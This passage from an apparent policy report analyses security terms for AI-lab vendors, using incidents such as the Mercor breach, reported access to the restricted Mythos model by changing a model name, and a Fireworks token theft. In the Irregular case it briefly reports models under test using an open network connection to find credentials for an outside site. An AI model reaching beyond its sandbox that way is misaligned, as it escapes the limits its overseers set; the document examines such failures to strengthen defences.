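| Shared logs and alerts | Unclear | Revealed | Revealed | Unclear |
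| Notice within hours | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Limited |
| Rehearsed cut-off | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing | Nothing |
| Prompt deletion | Limited | Unclear | Nothing | Limited |
| Sub-vendor rules and fixed versions | Prevented | Unclear | Nothing | Unclear |
| Inspection | Unclear | Unclear | Prevented | Unclear |

Nearly half of the answers are "unclear". Even the others are judgements about what would probably have happened.

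There is now stronger evidence that using fixed versions would have helped Mercor. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its workers in June, attributes the intruder's access to the LiteLLM malware, which users of fixed versions did not receive. The letter wrongly calls LiteLLM a code-scanning tool, so its account of how the intruder got in deserves some caution. It also says that Mercor "quickly detected" the activity, although the access lasted from 24 to 30 March. Outsiders can't tell whether better alerts would have helped without knowing when the first alarm went off.

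The Mythos column depends on Bloomberg's account. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the access quite credible. How the group got in is less certain. A permission check would have stopped a contractor who had access only to other models and guessed where to find this one. It would not have stopped someone using a login shared by a contractor with permission to use Mythos, though a device-bound key might have.

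At Fireworks, one-hour tokens would probably have limited the damage, unless the intruder could still request new ones. The intruder opened Uber's data the day after Fireworks began to contain the breach, and by then any token stolen before containment began would have expired. Rehearsing the cut-off would have helped little, because Uber and Notion both disconnected within a day of hearing from their provider, but they heard too late.

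Irregular's case began with an open network connection. The models then found credentials for an outside site, but nobody got in with a stolen vendor login, so the agreement's login rules would have made no difference. A developer that sends every vendor the same security questionnaire could easily have focused on passwords and never asked about the connection.

### Cost to small vendors, and fewer of them

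Equipment is a small part of the cost compared with skilled staff. Two hardware keys for each of 400 people, at an assumed $30 each, cost $24,000. After its incidents, METR hired a security lead, bought more help from consultants and planned to add a full-time security engineer. Adding one engineer to a firm of 12 testers increases its staff by 8 per cent.

OpenAI's data-processing terms for suppliers require "reasonable and appropriate" measures, taking their cost into account. This is fair to small firms, but after a breach it leaves both sides arguing about what was reasonable. A better way to reduce the burden on a small vendor is to give it less to protect. If the developer provides the workspace and login system, the vendor needs far less equipment of its own.

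Strict terms could still drive small firms out of the market and leave a few large ones that all the developers use. Competing developers already share vendors such as Mercor and Irregular.

An existing OpenAI term may add to this pressure by barring subcontractors' named staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. The rule makes leaks of methods between competitors less likely, but it is harder on small vendors. If four developers all applied it, a firm with 12 testers serving them would have only three people for each, while a large firm could staff four full teams. Developers could apply the rule only to people who see confidential methods, and accept one another's inspection reports so that a small vendor pays for one inspection instead of four.

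### Testing against a deadline

Irregular says developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. A single 24-hour wait for approval would use up a third to a half of that time, and a 15-day objection period would be several times longer than the whole test. If security rules make testing too slow, a developer might release a model with less testing, which could do more harm than the breach the rules were meant to prevent.

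The developer can do most of the work in advance by approving people, sub-vendors and the basic environment once a quarter. Before each run, someone then only has to confirm that outside connections fail and that no target's name matches a real website. The name check has to be repeated because people register new domain names all the time. Both checks take minutes if automated. Anything unusual, such as live internet access, should get a longer review, and the developer should delay the release if necessary.

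### Watching contract workers

A rule that requires "full monitoring" could lead a contractor to record the screens, keystrokes and faces of its workers, many of whom work part-time from home on their own computers. The recordings could also become a target for thieves, as the reported theft of interview videos from Mercor suggests.

The agreement avoids most of this by logging what happens to the developer's files and not recording the worker's camera or keystrokes. These logs won't detect someone copying text by hand, but a contractor can reduce that risk by showing each person only a small part of the work. Workers should be able to see their own log entries, and the contractor should not use the logs to judge productivity.

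Workers also need timely notice when their own data leaks. Mercor emailed them about an investigation in early April, but its full letter is dated 25 June, 87 days after the intruder's access ended. Mercor says reviewing the stolen files took time. A contract could still require an interim notice within 30 days to everyone whose identity documents were on the affected systems, so they could freeze their credit.

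### Keeping the endpoint's address secret

A secret address can add little protection, as the reports about Mythos show, though vendors and developers may defend it as a free extra layer. A security executive quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* said the group had reportedly needed only to change a model name.

Because companies name things in patterns, an outsider may be able to narrow an address down to 1,000 possibilities. Trying one per second, they would find it within 17 minutes. A long random address would be practically impossible to guess, but it would be a shared password that ends up in settings files and logs. The developer could not revoke one person's access without changing the address for everyone.

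Keeping the address secret does no harm, as long as nobody counts it as a control. Before giving any vendor access to a restricted model, the developer can request that model by its exact address and name from an account that has permission only for other models, and confirm that the system refuses.
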